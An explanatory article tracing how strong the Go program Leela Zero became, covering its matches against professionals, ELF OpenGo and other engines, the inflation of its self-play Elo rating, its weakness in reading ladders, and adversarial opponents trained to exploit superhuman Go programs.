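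The same method also worked for chess. Another group adapted the program into Leela Chess Zero, with volunteers' computers again playing the games and a central server collecting them. Tanksley and Wunsch report that it won a cup for computer programs in February 2019, playing on a par with the best conventional engines. According to Haque, Wei and Müller's *On the Road to Perfection* (2022), it had passed AlphaZero's published chess strength by 2020. The Chess Programming Wiki records that in April of that year it beat Stockfish 52½–47½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, although Stockfish won the next season's final. Its developers also train separate networks on the self-play games of earlier networks, and the separate networks are stronger than the ones that played the games.

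## How strong Leela Zero became, and when

The first good evidence that Leela Zero could beat professionals came on 15 March 2018, four months after volunteers started playing training games, when it won an online game against the Korean professional Hajin Lee. Bonobo (2018), in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS*, lists Leela Zero's hardware as four GTX 1080 graphics cards. Another user in the same thread wrote that the program took about 10 seconds a move at 7,000 to 8,000 search steps a second, or roughly 75,000 steps per move. That user estimated that it would play equally well on a single GTX 1080 Ti with 30 seconds a move, or on a mid-range card with 100 seconds.

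Leela Zero won by 2.5 points according to its own count, or 7.5 according to a user who thought the program had scored one corner wrongly. The small margin means little, because Leela Zero was trained to win, by any margin. But the result shows professional strength at most, because it was one game and Lee was not among the world's top players.

Around the same time, professionals were playing Leela Zero on the Chinese platform Yike. Shine reported that it had crushed many of them, including national champions, but had also made "some very amateurish mistakes". The article does not give the number of games, the hardware or the thinking times. The word "many" suggests that some of the professionals won.

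### Third place in Fuzhou

On 27 and 28 April 2018, Leela Zero came third of eight programs at a tournament in Fuzhou, China. Results posted in *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt*, a thread started by Vargo (2018), show that it won three games in the preliminary rounds and lost two, to FineArt and PhoenixGo, both from the Chinese company Tencent. In the game against PhoenixGo, which the game database Go4Go also lists, Leela Zero lost a very large group of stones. It lost to PhoenixGo again in the semi-final, then beat TSGo for third place. It apparently played with a 20-block network, larger than the project's official one.

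The result showed that at least two programs were probably stronger than Leela Zero, although the entrants used different hardware. The tournament ranked programs only against each other, so it does not show how any of them would do against people.

### Pascutto's claim and the defeat by ELF OpenGo

On 24 May 2018, Pascutto told the European Go Federation that he was sure Leela Zero had surpassed humans altogether. He saw no reason to train it much further except to gain some margin and reach the same level on mobile phones. He said it already beat strong professionals on a home desktop, but he gave no match results.

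In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, published some three weeks earlier, Tian and Zitnick (2018) reported that Facebook's program had beaten Leela Zero's network of 25 April by 198 games to 2. They had first announced 200–0, but the Leela Zero team pointed out a problem, which turned out to be that Leela Zero had received less thinking time than intended. Facebook reran the match with 50 seconds a move for both sides. The later paper by Tian and colleagues reports a longer series that ended 980–18, a difference of about 700 Elo points.

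ELF also played four professionals from the world's top 30: Kim Ji-seok (ranked third), Shin Jin-seo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). It played five games against each and won all 20. ELF ran on a single V100 card for up to 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, while the humans could think as long as they liked. Most games took three to four hours. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning.

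Leela Zero and the professionals both lost almost every game to ELF, but we can't tell which of the two was stronger without knowing how far ELF was above the professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, calculate that a 20–0 record only establishes a win rate above about 83%, with 95% confidence. That is a lead of at least 280 Elo points, with no upper limit. If ELF's lead was 280 points, the April network was 420 points weaker than the professionals and would have won about 8% of its games against them. If the lead was 1,000 points, the network was 300 points stronger than the professionals and would have won about 85%.

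AlphaGo's published ratings allow a rough guess within this range. Tian and colleagues consider ELF's final network arguably comparable to the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, which Wang and colleagues rate at about 4,500. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol implies that he was about 240 points lower, at 3,500. ELF's final network would then be 1,000 points above Lee Sedol, and the prototype that played Leela Zero, which was about 150 points weaker, would be 850 above him. That puts Leela Zero's April network 150 points above Lee Sedol, enough to win about 70% of games. Each step could be off by a hundred points or more.

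By the time of the interview, the network had trained for another month, partly on ELF's games. Pascutto may well have been right that it was better than any human, but the public evidence did not yet show that it could reliably beat the best professionals.

### Catching up with ELF

Leela Zero did better in Tencent's own tournament in June 2018. According to the forum thread *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition* (2018), it won six of its seven preliminary games, losing only to FineArt. It beat ELF and Golaxy, a Chinese program that had beaten the leading professional Ke Jie in April. In the next stage, in July, it lost to ELF, lost twice to FineArt and failed to reach the last four. One of its other losses was to the program AQ, whose developer said he had tripled his computing power for the game. Operators entered some moves by hand and made mistakes.

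Leela Zero used an unofficial 40-block network for at least the preliminaries, so these games do not show how strong the official network was at the time. The official network was still well behind. In a match probably played in the summer of 2018, official network number 160 lost 18–2 to a newer ELF network on one GTX 1080, with five minutes per game, according to a post in the *Leela Zero progress thread*.

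The gap had nearly closed by March 2019. Facebook had by then released ELF's final network, and two users tested it against Leela Zero's latest networks, which had 40 blocks. They posted these results in *LZ's progression*:

| Leela Zero network | Search for each side | Leela Zero's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| 211 | 60 seconds a move on two GTX 1080 Ti cards | 5–22 |
| 213 | 60 seconds a move on two GTX 1080 Ti cards | 12–14 |
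| 213 | 1,601 visits for Leela Zero, 3,201 for ELF | 18–19 |
| 214 | 60 seconds a move on two GTX 1080 Ti cards | 11–15 |
| 214 | 1,601 visits for Leela Zero, 3,201 for ELF | 22–28 |
| 214 | 1,601 visits for Leela Zero, 3,201 for ELF | 26–51 |

ELF got twice as many visits in some matches because its 20-block network takes about half as long to evaluate a position. Both settings therefore give the networks roughly equal computing time.

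Each of these matches is too short to settle much alone. Another user, hoa803, calculated from the 15–11 result that ELF's true win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 77%. The apparent jump from network 211 to network 213 is probably mostly luck too, since it would mean a gain of 230 Elo points in only two promotions. Together, networks 213 and 214 won 89 of 216 games, or 41%, which puts them about 60 Elo points behind ELF's final network, give or take roughly 50.

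ELF's final network was about 150 points stronger than the prototype that had beaten the professionals 20–0, so by March 2019 Leela Zero was probably somewhat stronger than that prototype. The matches at 60 seconds a move are especially useful for this comparison because Leela Zero usually completed 75,000 to 120,000 new simulations per move, about as many as the prototype had used against the professionals. This is the best evidence that Leela Zero had become superhuman, and it dates from ten months after Pascutto's interview.

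The comparison is weakened because the users ran both networks in Leela Zero's engine, whereas the professionals had played against ELF's own engine, which one forum user thought was "likely a fair bit stronger". A large difference between the engines could cancel out Leela Zero's lead over the prototype.

Wu tested Leela Zero much more thoroughly for the KataGo paper. He took roughly every fifth network from 30 to 225 and rated them together with KataGo and ELF in about 21,000 games. The last several Leela Zero networks rated well above ELF's final one. Network 214 was new in March 2019, so the last ones he tested are from that spring or later.

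Wu gave every program 1,600 visits per move, which favors Leela Zero's slower 40-block network. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF's search makes it about 200 Elo points stronger. A Leela Zero network that was as strong as ELF at equal time would therefore be about 200 points stronger at equal visits. Wu's result is consistent with the users' results, and Leela Zero might not have led by as much in his tests if the programs had been given equal time on the same graphics card.

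Wang and colleagues later tested Leela Zero's last network, released on 15 February 2021. With up to 40,000 visits per move, it won most of its games against a KataGo network limited to 128 visits, a setting they estimate is already superhuman. They base that estimate partly on ELF's 20 games, assuming that ELF would win at least 90% of games against the best human. As a separate check, they note that on the online server KGS, KataGo bots playing without search ranked among Europe's top 100 players, and that search makes KataGo far stronger.

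Leela Zero never became the strongest program overall. It lost a game to Golaxy in May 2019 (Clark's 2019 thread, *Golaxy beats Leela Zero*), although it had beaten an earlier version of Golaxy the year before.

### Why its Elo of 13,400 says little

Users in the *Leela Zero progress thread* noticed at one point that the program's self-play Elo had reached 13,400. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. If the two ratings were on the same scale, AlphaGo Zero would win about one game in 300 billion billion against Leela Zero.

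DeepMind's and Leela Zero's ratings are on different scales. DeepMind anchored its ratings to matches against humans, whereas the Leela Zero project rated its first, random network at zero and added the gain each promoted network showed in its match against the previous one. For example, a network that won 243 of 437 games added 39 points. This makes the total prone to the usual inflation of self-play ratings.

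The method of promotion inflates the total further. A candidate is promoted only if it does well in its match, which favors lucky candidates, so the measured gain is too large on average. There had been more than 160 promotions by then, and an error of only 10 points in each would add more than 1,600 points.

The number of comparisons also affects the ratings. Tian and colleagues calculated ELF's ratings from networks 25,000 training steps apart, then from networks 50,000 steps apart. The first calculation, which added up more comparisons, gave the same networks higher ratings. It also missed a period of decline that appeared when all the networks played each other.

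One user looked up Leela Zero's 11.4 million games on DeepMind's training graph and concluded that it was probably close to AlphaGo Master. But most of Leela Zero's games came from networks much smaller than DeepMind's, so an equal number of games does not mean equal progress. Another user thought the graph's axis showed days, not games.

A match would settle the question, but nobody outside DeepMind can arrange one without AlphaGo Zero's weights. A user in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* pointed out that AlphaGo is retired and does not play other programs, so it will not be clear if or when one surpasses it.

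### Ladders

Even the late 40-block networks sometimes lost games because of ladders. In one of the March 2019 matches, network 214 was caught in a ladder, and so was ELF in another game.

A beginner can read a ladder just by following the zigzag and checking whether a stone of the wrong color is in its path. The program's search has to follow one line for dozens of moves to find the same answer. If the network rates the ladder poorly after a few moves, the search uses its simulations on other moves and never reaches the end of the ladder.

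Tian and colleagues tested ELF on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. The number of mistakes went up and down and never reached zero. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. The researchers suspect that this type of network is badly suited to ladders and memorizes particular cases instead of learning the general rule. Leela Zero has nearly the same design, so this probably applies to it too.

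ELF beat the professionals despite this weakness. In some of those games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, for example after it misread a ladder, but the humans could not keep their advantage. A program can be superhuman overall and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

### Opponents trained to exploit it

Wang and colleagues found a more serious weakness. They trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against KataGo and learned from its own moves rather than imitating KataGo's. The training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own.

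The adversary wins by luring its opponent into surrounding a small group of stones, then capturing the surrounding ring from outside. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting, KataGo lost 97% of its games against the adversary.

The same adversary then won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero's final network, which searched up to 40,000 visits per move. With so few wins, the true rate could be from about 3% to 12%. The adversary had never trained against Leela Zero, and during the games its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. An adversary trained against Leela Zero would probably win far more often.

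Losing 6% of games to this adversary is remarkable because it is a terrible Go player. When Wang and colleagues let the public play it on KGS, it ended up at around 17 kyu, about the level Pascutto remembers having had as a student. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 6% of games is about 475 points weaker than the opponent, which would make the adversary roughly as strong as a professional. The formula fails here because it assumes that one number can describe a player's strength against everyone.

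People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move without help from a computer. Other players have since done the same. So "superhuman" fairly describes Leela Zero's results against people who play normal, good Go, including the best professionals, but it does not mean that no human can beat the program. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before their work, although professionals had been studying with such programs for years.

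More training has not solved the problem so far. KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its self-play in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newer adversary still won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move. Pelrine also beat a program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network, so the weakness is not limited to Leela Zero's type of network. Leela Zero's training ended before the attack was known, so its final network never learned a defence against it.
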